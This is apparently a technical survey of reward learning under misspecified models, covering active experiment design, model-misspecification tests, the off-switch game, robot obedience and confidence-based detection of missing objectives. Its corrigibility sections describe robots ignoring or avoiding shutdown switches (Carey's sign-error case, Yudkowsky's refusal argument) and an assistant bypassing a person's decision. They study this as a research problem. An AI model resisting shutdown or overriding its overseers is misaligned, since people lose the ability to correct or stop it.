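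*Wrong Together* (2026) tests whether disagreement within an ensemble of models that simulate users reveals which of the ensemble's estimated contrasts are invalid. Disagreement was informative, scoring 0.87 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But when the most disputed 20% of contrasts went to humans instead, 54.8% of the remaining contrasts that the test could resolve were still invalid, down from 63.7%. Agreement was therefore a poor reason to skip human checks, even though disagreement was a good guide to which contrasts humans should check first.

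### When a wrong model picks the data

The two-experiment proof is an extreme case, because the learner gets no data at all where its model is wrong. More often the learner does get data there, but a wrong model picks the points. The three-part error of Tang and colleagues, averaged over the situations the model will face, is

E[(f̄ − f*)²] + E[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2E[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

where f* is the truth, f̄ the best candidate and f̂ the candidate actually learned.

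Their simplest test problem shows how large the second part of the error can be. The true curve is y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², the learner can fit only straight lines, and its predictions count equally for all x between −4 and 4. The best line, y = −1.67 + 2x, has an average squared error of 5.7, and no choice of data can reduce this part.

If the learner can measure anywhere in that range, the two ends are the most informative places under a straight-line model. Ignoring noise, the curve is at −15 on the left end and 1 on the right. The line y = −7 + 2x passes through both points, and its average squared error is 34.1. Measurements spread evenly over the range would have brought the error close to 5.7. The extra 28.4 comes entirely from where the learner measured. The third part is zero for a straight-line fit, but it matters for nonlinear models.

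The two data points also can't show the learner that its model is wrong, since a straight line can pass through any two points. The curve's bend is visible in the middle of the range, where the straight-line model predicts that data would be least informative.

Tang and colleagues combine their three criteria by multiplying information gain by a score for representativeness and a score for counteracting the model's bias. They estimate the bias score by training a second model that fits the same data but disagrees with the first.

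The product was tested on the curve, locating two sound sources, and predicting drug concentrations in the blood. In the last two tests, it chose less representative data than any other method and still predicted best, so representativeness alone doesn't explain the improvement.

However, the results depend on the weightings, and with some of them the method did worse than random choice on the sound and drug problems and on a harder version of the curve. Tang and colleagues have no systematic way to choose the weightings in advance. Barlas, Sloman and Kaski ran the method on their own drug problem in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference* (2025). With a misspecified model, its error was so much larger than the other methods' that they left it off the plot.

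For a missing consideration, multiplying the factors is a more basic obstacle than the settings. The near-or-far question has zero information gain, so the product is zero whatever the other two factors are. The method can correct for a wrongly shaped curve in an input that the learner already varies. It has to assume that questions about the omission still have some expected information gain under the learner's model.

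### More cautious learners

The maximin method of Abdulsamad and colleagues, which plans for the worst process within a set distance of the model, also gives questions about a missing consideration a score of zero. Its robust gain rises with the parameter α and equals ordinary information gain when α is 1, so it can never exceed the ordinary gain. The method can therefore lower the score of an overrated question, but it can't help with a question that was wrongly scored as worthless.

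The method helps with the errors it was built for. In a simulated comparison of two product variants, where the real counts varied more than the model assumed, the typical error fell from 0.106 with standard design and updating to 0.071 with α at 0.115. In a regression with more extreme noise than the model allowed, the error fell only from 0.257 to 0.247. The designer has to assume that reality lies within a limited distance of the model, because without a limit the worst case is that every experiment is useless.

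Barlas and colleagues instead change how strongly the data affect the learner's beliefs. Their generalised Bayesian update multiplies the prior by exp(−ω × loss), where the loss measures how badly a candidate fits an observation and ω sets the learning rate. With the usual log-probability loss and ω at 1, the update is Bayes' rule. They use the same loss to score possible experiments, so an observation that looks like an outlier has less influence on both the choice of experiment and the update.

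In one of the tests, which resembles reward learning, a simulated agent chooses ten times between two baskets of goods, and the learner infers its preferences. With ω at 0.6, the error was low whether or not the model was correct. The misspecification in these tests consisted of outliers and wrong assumptions about noise. In the drug problem, the method's caution also made it learn more slowly than the standard method when the model was correct.

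For the near-or-far question, every candidate has the same loss for each answer, so the update changes nothing and the generalised gain is also zero. The method has to assume that the parts of the data the model can't explain should get less weight. That makes sense for a faulty sensor, but a person who picks the far path every time is giving clean and consistent answers.

### Leaving room for an unknown error

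A designer can avoid assigning zero value to questions about a missing consideration by allowing that the model's predictions may be wrong. In engineering, *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* (2026) describes adding a discrepancy term δ(ξ), an unknown function of the experimental settings ξ, to the model's prediction. A common choice for δ is a Gaussian process, a flexible prior over smooth functions. The term helps keep the model's structural errors from distorting its parameter estimates.

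In the two-experiment example, the learner would now expect experiment 2 to return δ plus noise. If it gives δ an initial variance of σ² and counts information about δ as well as θ, the first run of experiment 2 is worth half a bit, the same as the first run of experiment 1. This removes the blind spot, and the learner soon discovers Δ.

The same idea could apply to rewards by adding an unknown function of the path, δ, to every candidate reward. This assumes that the omission depends on something the robot records. If the robot records the arm's path but not where the person is sitting, δ can capture a preference for paths on the left, but it will be wrong as soon as she moves to the left side of the table. *Uncertainty quantification in mechanics* recommends considering a discrepancy term when predictions get worse under new conditions or when the errors vary with the settings. A learner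 that never runs experiment 2 can't observe either sign.

### Testing all the candidates at once

Ma and colleagues test directly whether any of the candidates is right. After n observations, they calculate

E = (probability of the data under a rival prediction) / (highest probability of the data under any one candidate)

The learner must fix the rival prediction for each observation before seeing it. The current candidates get an advantage, because the denominator uses the single candidate that best fits all the observations in hindsight. In the first stage, the learner rejects the whole set of candidates when E reaches 40.

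The false-alarm guarantee comes from comparing the probability the rival gives the data with the probability the true candidate gives it. If one of the candidates is right, the ratio of the first to the second starts at 1, and its expected value never rises above 1, whatever rival the learner uses and however it picks the experiments. By Ville's inequality, the chance that such a ratio ever reaches 40 is at most 1 in 40. The same limit applies to E, which can't be larger than this ratio because the best-fitting candidate gives the data at least as high a probability as the true one.

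The learner can therefore check after every observation without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If it revises the model and starts again, the threshold rises to 120 for the second stage and higher for later ones, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm below 5%. In simulations with an adequate model, the first-stage test gave a false alarm 2.1% of the time, within the permitted 2.5%.

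The near-or-far question shows how quickly the test can work. Every candidate predicts "far" with probability 0.5. A rival that predicts it with probability 0.9 multiplies E by 1.8 each time she says "far", so seven such answers in a row take E past 40. A rival with no theory, which starts from even odds and predicts each answer from the proportions of her earlier answers, needs nine. A robot could learn in this way that its candidates are inadequate before anyone had named the missing feature, provided that it asked the question.

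Finding a revealing question is harder. Ma and colleagues do it by proposing a change to the model together with an experiment that would test it. They score each pair by how far the changed model's predictions are from the closest predictions the current model can make with a single setting of its parameters. Using a single setting matters because different settings can fit different answers. A large laptop weight can explain the person's answers when the laptop is in front of her, and a weight of zero can explain them when the laptop is at the far end of the table, but no single weight explains both sets of answers.

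Ma and colleagues analyse an idealised case with the same structure. If a share w of the experiments is of one kind and the rest are of the other, the average evidence per experiment against the current model is 2w(1 − w), in natural-log units. This is zero if all the experiments are of one kind and highest, at 0.5, if they are evenly split. With an even split, reaching the threshold of 40 takes seven or eight experiments in theory, and their simulations needed 12% to 28% more.

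The main test used 400 simulated systems, each with a mechanism that the starting model left out, such as a response that levels off instead of growing steadily. A policy trained on 2,000 other systems could run up to 32 experiments on each of the 400.

| Method | Exact mechanism recovered |
|---|---|
| Experiments spread evenly | 47.0% |
| Experiments where candidates disagree | 57.75% |
| Revision whenever the fit looks poor | 62.0% |
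| Much larger library of candidate mechanisms | 77.0% |
| Class-level test, with changes and experiments chosen separately | 79.5% |
| Class-level test, with changes and experiments chosen together | 89.5% |

Choosing experiments on which the candidates disagreed worked better than spreading the experiments evenly, so disagreement is still a useful guide when the candidates differ in relevant ways. The larger library recovered fewer mechanisms than the best method and required fitting 422 candidate models per system, compared with 46. When the researchers refitted the current model's parameters for each experiment during scoring, recovery fell from 89.5% to 70.5%, which confirms the importance of using a single parameter setting across experiments.

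In these 400 systems, the method could always build the missing mechanism from its library of possible changes. Ma and colleagues also tested it on 200 systems whose mechanisms were outside the library, including sudden switching and several kinds of memory. In 88% of them, the method correctly reported that its library was insufficient, and in 5.5% it chose a wrong mechanism. When changes and experiments were chosen separately, the figures were 70% and 14%.

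To repair a model, the method has to assume that its library can express the missing mechanism and that some available experiment would expose it. To report that something is missing, it needs only the second assumption, but it looks for experiments that would reveal a change it can already describe. A small amount of exploration, weighted at 10% in these tests, makes its choices somewhat more varied. For a reward learner, someone would have to write the library as a list of features that might be missing.

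In reward inference, each experiment would be a question to a person. Ma and colleagues evaluate only on systems that a learner can test repeatedly, and the best method used 18.7 experiments per system on average. A person may get tired of that many questions or change her mind halfway through. If she changes her mind, the false-alarm guarantee would no longer apply, because it requires one fixed candidate to be right throughout.

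## Deferring to a person when the reward model lacks features

A person can correct a robot without waiting for it to ask a question, by ordering it to do something else or switching it off. The robot then has to decide whether to defer to her, and a missing feature distorts that decision in much the same way as it distorts the value of a question.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot with one planned action, worth an unknown amount U to the person it serves. The robot can act at once without consulting her, or switch itself off, which is worth 0. It can also announce the action and wait for her to allow it or press the off switch. The robot's only aim is to maximise her utility.

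A rational person allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the expected value of max(U, 0). Without her, the robot can only compare the expected value of U with 0. The difference is what it gains by deferring:

Gain = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

This is again the value of information, where the information is her decision. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot assigns some probability to U being above zero and some to U being below zero.

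Suppose the robot believes that the utility U of its action is 10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1. Acting at once has an expected utility of 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. Waiting for the person's decision has an expected utility of 9, because she would stop the action if it were harmful. The robot therefore waits if the delay reduces utility by less than 0.5. If the harmful candidate is missing from the hypothesis space, the robot is certain that U is 10. Acting and waiting then both have an expected utility of 10, so the robot acts without deferring if the delay reduces utility at all.

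Uncertainty alone doesn't restore the gain from waiting. In the coffee example, route A was worth 10 under one candidate and 0 under the other, while its true reward was −20. The robot can take A, switch off, or announce A and wait. Neither candidate makes A harmful, so the robot expects no gain from waiting at any belief, even with 50% on each candidate. To have a reason to wait, it needs a candidate under which the person would be right to stop it.

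People also press the switch by mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this with the Boltzmann formula, and their beta is a temperature. Converted to the convention used here, she allows the action with probability

π(U) = 1 / (1 + exp(−βU))

When the hypothesis space includes both candidates, waiting is better than acting only if beta is above about 0.3. Without the harmful candidate, acting is better at every finite beta, because her pressing the switch could only be a mistake.

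For a robot whose belief about U is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues split the gain into two parts:

Gain = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(correction)

Here π′ is the slope of π, which measures how strongly her decision responds to U, and a correction is any decision that overrides the robot's best guess. The second part is the robot's expected loss if the switch were pressed at random. An omitted feature usually makes σ² too small. For a rational person and a mean of 5, the gain from waiting is 0.42 if the correct variance is 25. If omitted features account for 21 of that 25, the robot uses a variance of 4 and computes a gain of only 0.004.

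A missing feature can also weaken her influence by making the robot more confident in its own decision and less confident in hers. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, describe deference as depending on both kinds of confidence. If the robot infers beta from her past behaviour, choices that its features can't explain look erratic, so it infers a lower beta and has less reason to wait for her decision.

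A designer can't solve this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations of the game, the person did best when the robot's variance matched that of the correct posterior, and extra uncertainty harmed her more when the robot had more actions to choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left the effect of a misspecified model to future work.

### Obedience to orders

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues took up the misspecified case with a robot that receives a stream of orders. At each step the person orders an action, and the robot either carries it out or does something else. She knows the reward weights θ but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot doesn't know θ and estimates it from her orders, including the current one, before deciding what to do. The paper tracks two quantities:

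Obedience = P(the robot's action is the one she ordered)

Autonomy advantage = E[R(the robot's action) − R(the ordered action)]

A robot that always obeys a person has an obedience of 1 and an advantage of zero, so it can only do better than her orders by disobeying some of them. Milli and colleagues prove that a robot with a correct model, acting on the posterior mean of θ, never has a negative expected advantage, and that it obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. As its estimate of θ improves, it eventually follows her orders only when they are the best action. Its long-run advantage can be larger when she is more erratic, but it learns more slowly from her.

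These results assume that the robot can represent θ. To see what happens when it can't, the researchers ran simulations with randomly drawn weights and features. By default, there are 10 actions and 10 features, and beta is 0.5. The robot uses the maximum-likelihood estimate, meaning the weights that make the orders so far most probable.

| Robot's features | Obedience | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
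| Some missing | Lower than with the correct model | Can be negative |
| Correct | Falls as the robot learns | Positive, rising to the maximum |
| Irrelevant ones added | Higher than with the correct model | Positive, eventually reaching the same maximum |

A negative advantage means that the person would have been better off with a robot that simply did as it was told.

The asymmetry arises because the robot can carry out an order only if some list of weights makes that order the best action. Suppose three paths for the cup are equally good on the table and laptop features, with inefficiency scores of 1, 2 and 3. She orders the middle one because it keeps the cup furthest from her face. A robot that prefers efficient movement takes the first path, and one that prefers inefficient movement takes the third. Apart from a tie at zero weight, no weight on efficiency makes the middle path best,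 so the robot overrides her. If it had also measured her distance from the cup, some weights would have made the middle path best.

Irrelevant features have the opposite effect. They give the robot more ways to explain the person's latest order, even a mistaken one, so while it has few orders to learn from, it can usually find weights that make the order seem right. As it receives more orders, it gradually learns that the extra weights are close to zero, so the harm is mostly delay. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err towards too many features, which is close to the advice of Park and Collins.

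An incorrect beta, by contrast, does not change the maximum-likelihood robot's actions. If the robot assumes half the true beta, it estimates weights twice as large and ranks the actions the same way. An incorrect beta can change the actions of a robot that uses the posterior mean, because that robot's prior has a fixed scale.

### The first-order test

Milli and colleagues use another property of the maximum-likelihood robot to detect missing features. According to the theorem, the robot follows a first order exactly when some candidate weights make that order optimal. After a single order, it looks for weights that make the order as probable as possible. If some weights make the order the best action, multiplying them all by a large number moves its probability towards 1. With a generous cap on weight size, the estimate therefore favours the order, and the robot obeys. A Bayesian robot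 may disobey such an order, because its prior can outweigh the evidence from one order.

Later disobedience proves little, since even a correct model leads the robot to overrule bad orders once it knows the person better. Disobedience to a first order means that no candidate could have justified what she asked for. The test runs as follows:

1. The robot obeys every order for an initial period, which was ten orders in the simulations.
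2. For each of those orders, it works out what it would have done if that order had been the first and only one.
3. If it would have followed nearly all of them, it starts acting on its own estimate. If not, it concludes that features are probably missing and obeys from then on.

In the simulations, this robot earned more than the ordinary maximum-likelihood robot when features were missing, and did as well when none were missing. The test works only if the person rarely gives an order that is wrong under every possible set of weights. If she often does, the robot stays obedient unnecessarily, and she loses the benefit of its judgement.

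The test is weakest when only a few features are missing. With one feature in the robot's model, only two of ten actions can be best, the one with the highest value and the one with the lowest, so most orders would fail the test. But with ten actions and nine randomly drawn features, every action is almost certainly best under some weights. By the theorem, a robot missing one feature out of ten would then follow every first order and pass, however much the missing feature mattered to the person.

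It also checks each order separately, so unlike the class-level test of Ma and colleagues, it doesn't detect when no single list of weights can justify all the orders. The push from the cup example would also pass the check, because lowering the cup is the best action for someone who cares only about the table.

### A sign error and an ignored shutdown order

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, asked how a faulty reward model affects a robot's response to shutdown orders. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a kind of assistance game, a machine tries to maximise a person's reward without knowing what that reward is. Carey's robot can take a risky action worth 2 − 52θ to the person or a safe one worth 1, where θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability. In 10% of cases, a programmer has made a sign error, and the robot values the risky action at 2 + 52θ instead.

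The correct robot thinks the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. If its only alternative were to switch off, its gain from deferring would be 1 by the formula above. The faulty robot thinks the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both values are positive, so its gain is zero, and no order can change its decision, since an order only tells it about θ. There is a 5% chance that the robot is faulty and θ is 1, in which case she loses 50. This lowers the game's expected value by 2.5, and she can never earn more than 2, so no strategy of hers makes the game worth playing.

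Adding an off switch doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it. Carey then hard-coded the response, so the person can order the safe action and then a shutdown. A working robot takes the safe action and earns a reward of 1. A faulty one ignores the first order, but the second stops it, so the average reward is 0.9. The improvement disappears if the faulty robot can avoid the states in which the switch works. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when nothing is wrong. A reward equal to what it expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the switch slightly lowers its reward, but fails if avoidance slightly raises it, for example because the robot can reuse the switch's parts.

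Carey also treats the safeguard of Milli and colleagues as a check on how well the robot predicts the person's actions, and constructs a case that defeats it. The robot's software records a good action and a bad one as the same action. The person always chooses the good one and the robot predicts her perfectly, but when the trial period ends, it carries out the bad one. A robot without the body-distance feature is in a similar position if it treats the near and far paths as interchangeable.

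Carey favours a small shutdown module as a remedy, one that is simple enough to verify and can override the rest of the system. The robot must have no incentive to remove or ignore the module, even when the reward, the prior or the list of actions is wrong. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but does not give one.

### Replies from the defenders of assistance games

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a related criticism. He argues that a capable machine has a better option than accepting shutdown, which is to refuse, extract whatever information people can still provide, and then maximise its final estimate of their utility function. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had already noted that a robot with other sources of information might disable its switch, learn, and only then decide. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the off-switch game paper, replied in Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And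 Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) that Yudkowsky's scenario ends badly only if the prior gives the true utility function zero probability. Even then, he argued, people would probably be far better off than without the machine if the prior includes a function that is 0.1% off, meaning that maximising it still gives them 99.9% of what they could have had.

Russell's reply is correct as stated, but it defines closeness by outcomes, whereas Bayesian learning favours the candidate that best predicts behaviour. In the coffee example, this led the robot to the harmful route A. His reply therefore works when the prior contains a candidate with nearly the right consequences and the evidence favours that candidate. Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can write down such a prior and learning rule. He adds that a machine stops investigating when it expects no more useful evidence, which can happen long before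 it is certain.

Hadfield-Menell made a more modest case in an interview with Filan (2021), describing assistance games as primarily an analytical tool. He said that building one directly into a current system would not meaningfully reduce existential risk, because current inference methods cannot track the necessary uncertainty. He took this as a reason to invest in estimating uncertainty about utilities.

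Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, examined other assumptions of the game. If the person is not rational but wrongly stops good actions 10% of the time, the value of waiting in the first example above falls from 9 to 8.1, and the robot acts at once. Penalizing feedback or playing many rounds can also end strict deference. They found some reassurance in how their agents failed, because agents told to stop typically paused or asked about something else and were unlikely to carry out the rejected plan. But the true objective was among those agents' candidates. A commenter on the post called misspecification the deeper problem, since a robot can cope with an irrational person if it knows how she is irrational.

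Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, gives two further reasons why deference may fail. An agent may not value learning, and one that does may still not learn people's actual preferences. *The Veto Variable* (2026) conjectures that agents in practice normally have settled goals, though it acknowledges rival views.

### Private information

A robot can also have a good reason not to defer. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) study an assistant that knows something the person doesn't. The person wants some files deleted and knows whether her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0. The assistant knows only whether the available code was written for version 1.0 or 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

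| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always waits, her best policy is to allow the code only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. If it runs old code at once and waits only with new code, the average is 1.75. The assistant bypasses her on old code because that gives her a higher average payoff. It has the correct payoffs and differs from her only in information that they could share. If it can tell her everything it has observed, always deferring is again among the best policies.

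Now suppose that running old code also has a side effect worth −4 to her, and the assistant's payoffs leave this out. It still runs old code at once, and the average true payoff falls to −0.25, compared with 0 if it always waited. Telling her which code it has would still give her the information she needs to decide, but when the code is old and sending the message reduces the payoff, the assistant has no reason under its own payoffs to wait for her decision. Garber and colleagues caution that the payoff in their game may not capture everything a person wants, in which case the policy that maximises it isn't always desirable.

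## Detecting a missing objective from poor fit

A robot has to detect that features are missing before it can defer to a person for that reason. The first-order test of Milli and colleagues checks whether any reward weights would make an order the best action, so each order either passes or fails. Bobu and colleagues use a graded measure, the rationality parameter beta, which they call situational confidence in this role. They infer beta together with the reward weights, and take a low beta under every candidate as a sign that none fits. Beta reflects the robot's model as much as the person, because someone with a clear and steady aim looks random to a robot that has no feature for that aim.

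Bobu and colleagues took the idea from research on robots that move among pedestrians. They applied it to physical corrections in 2018 and extended it to full demonstrations in 2020.

### Predicting where a pedestrian will walk

*Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) studies a small quadcopter flying through a room where a person is walking. The quadcopter predicts her movements as if she were heading for a known goal by the most direct route. It scores each possible step by adding the step's length to the distance remaining afterward, then turns the scores into probabilities with the Boltzmann formula. Its predictions go wrong if she walks around a coffee spill that isn't in the robot's model, or heads for a place that isn't on its list of goals.

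Suppose she can take a one-metre step in any of four directions and her goal is far away. A step to the side has a reward 1 lower than a step towards the goal, and a step backwards has a reward 2 lower. With beta at 10, the quadcopter gives the step towards the goal a probability of 0.9999. With beta at 0.05, it gives that step 0.26 and each of the others about 0.24 or 0.25. Over several steps, the low beta spreads the predicted positions in all directions, so the quadcopter has to leave her more room.

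Fisac and colleagues estimate beta from her movements. The robot keeps a probability for each of about ten values, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, and updates them by Bayes' rule after every movement. If 10 and 0.05 were the only two values, one step to the side would favour 0.05 by about 5,500 to 1, while one step towards the goal would favour 10 by less than 4 to 1. The robot would therefore lose confidence after one step to the side and need seven steps towards the goal to regain it. To let confidence recover sooner, the method evens out the probabilities a little between updates, which gives older observations less weight. When she might be heading for any of several known goals, the robot infers the goal and beta together.

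The researchers recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them around a simulated quadcopter, comparing a version that inferred beta with versions that fixed it at 0.05 and 10. When the goal was known and the floor was clear, all three performed about equally well. When people walked round a spill, the version that inferred beta kept a safe distance almost every time and reached its destination sooner than the fixed versions, which both came closer to people. In the last set-up, people walked to two known goals and then to an unlisted one. The three versions kept similar distances, but the one that inferred beta finished several seconds earlier. The recorded walkers could not react to the quadcopter, so the tests don't show what happens when people step aside for it.

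In *Confidence-aware motion prediction for real-time collision avoidance*, Fridovich-Keil, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) analysed the safety of the combined system in more depth and flew a real quadcopter near a pedestrian. They say the system's predictions "degrade gracefully" when a person moves unexpectedly.

The quadcopter already has its goal, and when it has low confidence in its predictions of the pedestrian, it keeps further away from her. A household robot that is learning its goal from a person has no equivalent response. A low beta is a reason to distrust its interpretation of the person's input, but isn't enough to work out what the person wants.

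### Inferring the weights and beta together

For a demonstrated path ξ, Bobu and colleagues use the choice formula with a cost C in place of a reward, which gives P(ξ | θ, β), the probability of the path under given weights and beta. The update then applies to pairs of weights and beta, where b is the probability of a pair before the demonstration and b′ its probability afterwards:

b′(θ, β) = P(ξ | θ, β) · b(θ, β) / Σ P(ξ | θ′, β′) · b(θ′, β′)

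The algorithm for demonstrations has four steps:

1. Make a list of weights. Each of the three features gets a weight of 0, 0.5 or 1, and scaling every combination to length one leaves 19 different lists.
2. Pair each list with nine values of beta from 0.01 to 100, and give all 171 pairs the same starting probability.
3. Draw random weights and compute the best path for each, until there are 1,500 paths to stand in for everything the person could have shown.
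4. For each demonstration, compute its probability under every pair, multiply by the pair's current probability, and rescale so that the results sum to one.

The third step is a heuristic. Bobu and colleagues found that it produced varied and plausible paths, but they have no theoretical justification for it.

A smaller example with invented numbers shows how the two inferences interact. The robot has two candidate objectives. One concerns only the table, and the other concerns only the laptop. The person can choose among four paths. A path that stays low over the table has a penalty of 0 under the table objective and 3 under the laptop objective. A path that swings wide of the laptop has a penalty of 3 under the table objective and 0 under the laptop objective. A direct path has a penalty of 2 under both, and a path that keeps the cup far from her body has a penalty of 3 under both.

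| Beta | Low path, table candidate | Low path, laptop candidate | Far-from-body path, either candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.81 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The entries are the probabilities of the path she demonstrates. If she shows the low path, the table candidate's total probability rises from 50% to 82%, and its most probable beta is 10. If she shows the path far from her body, both candidates stay at 50%, and the most probable beta under each is 0.01. If the robot's beta were fixed at 1, both candidates would also stay at 50%, but the robot would have no record that both explanations were poor.

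Beta falls in this example because her path was worse than the alternatives on two things the robot measures, the table and the laptop. If the path far from her body had been as low as the low path, the robot would have taken it for a perfect demonstration of keeping the cup low.

### Why the weights need a fixed length

Doubling every weight and halving beta gives the same probability for every path, because the choice formula uses only their product. If the weights could have any length, a robot might explain a random-looking demonstration with a beta of 50 and tiny weights, or with a beta of 0.5 and weights a hundred times larger, and no data could distinguish the two. Bobu and colleagues therefore restrict the weights to length one, so that a low beta can only mean that the candidate objective predicts the demonstrator's behaviour poorly.

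This makes beta comparable between candidates on the same task, but not between tasks. If every feature were a distance, measuring in centimetres instead of metres would divide the fitted beta by 100. Each task therefore needs its own threshold for a "low" beta, and Bobu and colleagues suggest calibrating it on a few simulated demonstrations. Their examples include one generated from an objective the robot lacks, so someone has to think of at least one plausible omission in advance.

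### How low beta returns belief to the prior

When beta is low, a demonstration hardly changes the robot's belief about the weights. Suppose a path's cost is 3 lower under candidate 1 than under candidate 2, and the sum in the choice formula is the same for both. The likelihood ratio in favour of candidate 1 is then exp(3β), which is 20 to 1 when beta is 1 and 1.03 to 1 when beta is 0.01. After five such demonstrations, the ratio is 3.3 million to 1 when beta is 1 and 1.16 to 1 when beta is 0.01.

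When beta is zero, every candidate gives every path the same probability, so the posterior over weights equals the prior. The lowest value on the grid is 0.01, so demonstrations still affect the posterior. Even at that value, a hundred demonstrations with the same gap would together favor one candidate over another by 20 to 1.

Returning to the prior protects the robot from learning something false, but the prior may itself lead to a bad action. In the coffee example, a robot that ignored the person's input and couldn't ask her questions would take the safe route C if its prior gave the candidates even odds. If its prior put 90% on candidate 1, it would take the harmful route A.

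### Ways to respond to low confidence

Bobu and colleagues describe several uses for the joint belief, depending on the task. When a person and a robot are working together, for instance carrying an object, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. It does so if, for every candidate θ,

the most probable value of β given θ < ε

where ε is the threshold. With ε at 0.05 in the four-path example, the path far from her body would trigger the question and the low path wouldn't. The laptop candidate explains the low path badly too, but one good explanation is enough to prevent the alarm. Unlike the class-level test of Ma and colleagues, this rule has no guaranteed limit on false alarms.

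A robot carrying out a mostly known task can instead discard the input that failed the test and continue. This wastes the person's time, and if she was objecting to something serious, the robot keeps doing it.

The robot can also use the belief without any threshold, by choosing the plan with the lowest expected cost over all candidates. Poorly explained input then changes the plan very little, for the reason given above. A variant multiplies each candidate's cost by its beta before averaging:

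minimise E[β · C(plan; θ)]

Suppose the table and laptop candidates are equally probable, with a beta of 1 for the table and 0.1 for the laptop. Plan A has a cost of 0 under the table candidate and 3 under the laptop candidate, while plan B has costs of 2 and 0. Without weighting by beta, the expected costs are 1.5 for A and 1 for B, so the robot would choose B. With the weighting, they are 0.15 and 1, so it chooses A because the table candidate, which explains her behaviour better, counts for more.

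The weighting helps only when some candidates fit better than others. If beta is 0.01 under all of them, every plan's score shrinks by the same factor, so the weighting doesn't change the ranking. A missing objective is most likely when all the candidates fit this poorly, so a designer who wants the robot to behave differently in that case needs the threshold or some other rule.

Bobu (2020) proposes another response in *Detecting Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Robot Learning from Human Input*, a short summary of this work. The robot would keep several hypothesis spaces and switch to a more expressive one when confidence is very low under every candidate. The larger space would need more data and computation.

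### Twelve people and a robot arm

To test the method on real demonstrations, Bobu and colleagues asked 12 people to guide a seven-joint robot arm holding a cup of coffee from the upper shelf of a cupboard, across a laptop, to just above a table. Each person practised first. The researchers told them which aspect of the movement to prioritise, then analysed the recordings with the algorithm above. The robot's features were always efficiency, distance from the table and distance from the laptop.

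In the first scenario, people had to keep the cup away from the laptop, an objective the robot could represent. Ten of the 12 demonstrations gave high confidence in the correct weights. For one good demonstration, belief peaked at a beta of 100, the highest value available. When the researchers combined all 12, the peak fell to about 1 because two people had come too close to the laptop. The robot was still more certain of the weights than after one demonstration. Beta can therefore fall while certainty about the weights rises.

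In the second scenario, people had to keep the cup away from their own bodies, and the robot had no feature for that. The robot's belief spread almost evenly over all the weights and concentrated on the lowest values of beta. Combining the 12 demonstrations shifted even more of the belief to those values. The method was designed to produce this result. A robot with a fixed beta could only have compared the weights.

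The third scenario used the same instruction and the same start and end points for the arm, but the person began in a different position. Some people kept the cup away from both their bodies and the laptop. From one of these demonstrations, the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared only about the laptop. Other people took the shortest path that avoided their bodies and ignored the laptop, and their demonstrations gave low confidence under every candidate. With all 12 demonstrations combined, confidence was low, though slightly higher for the laptop than for anything else.

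The missing feature was the same in both scenarios, so whether the robot detected it depended on where the person was and which path she chose. Combining the demonstrations helped only because some people happened to ignore the laptop. A robot in a home would more often learn from one person, who may stand in the same place every day and give only demonstrations that the laptop feature explains well. More of these demonstrations would make the robot more confident in its mistake.

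In the fourth scenario, people had to keep the cup close to the table, and the robot had a feature for this. The feature adds up the distance to the table at every point on the path, so the best path drops straight to the tabletop and stays there. Most people instead lowered the cup gradually, a natural motion that is suboptimal under the robot's formula. From a single demonstration, the robot favoured several lists of weights, with none clearly the most likely. From all 12, it identified the correct list with reasonably high confidence.

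These results show that beta can separate a missing objective from a known one when the difference shows in the person's behaviour. They are weaker evidence of how often an alarm would be right, because Bobu and colleagues judged each scenario from the shape of the posterior and didn't report error rates for a particular threshold. Everyone in the study was also following an assigned objective. The method can't distinguish a missing feature from a wrong model of how people choose.

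### Handing control back to the user

*Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy* (Zurek, Bobu and colleagues, 2021) used beta to decide how much a robot should help. In shared autonomy, a person steers a robot arm and the robot blends in its own movements towards the task it infers. If the person's task isn't among those the robot knows, these movements pull the arm towards the wrong task.

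Their method estimates a separate beta for each known task:

β = t · k / (2 × excess cost)

t is the number of time steps so far, and k is the number of dimensions of the robot's action. The excess cost is the cost of the person's path so far, plus the minimum cost of finishing the task from where she is, minus the minimum cost of the whole task. The version used in the experiments adds a small constant to the excess cost. The person's share of control is 1/β, or 1 if β is 1 or less.

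Suppose a person has steered a seven-joint arm for 10 time steps, with an excess cost of 35 for a green goal and 45 for a purple one. With beta fixed at 1, Bayes' rule favours the green goal by exp(10), or about 22,000 to 1, and a robot that helps according to this belief takes over almost completely. If the robot instead estimates a beta for each goal, it gets 1 for green and 0.78 for purple, so she keeps full control. If the excess cost for the green goal had been 7, its beta would have been 5 and her share of control 20%.

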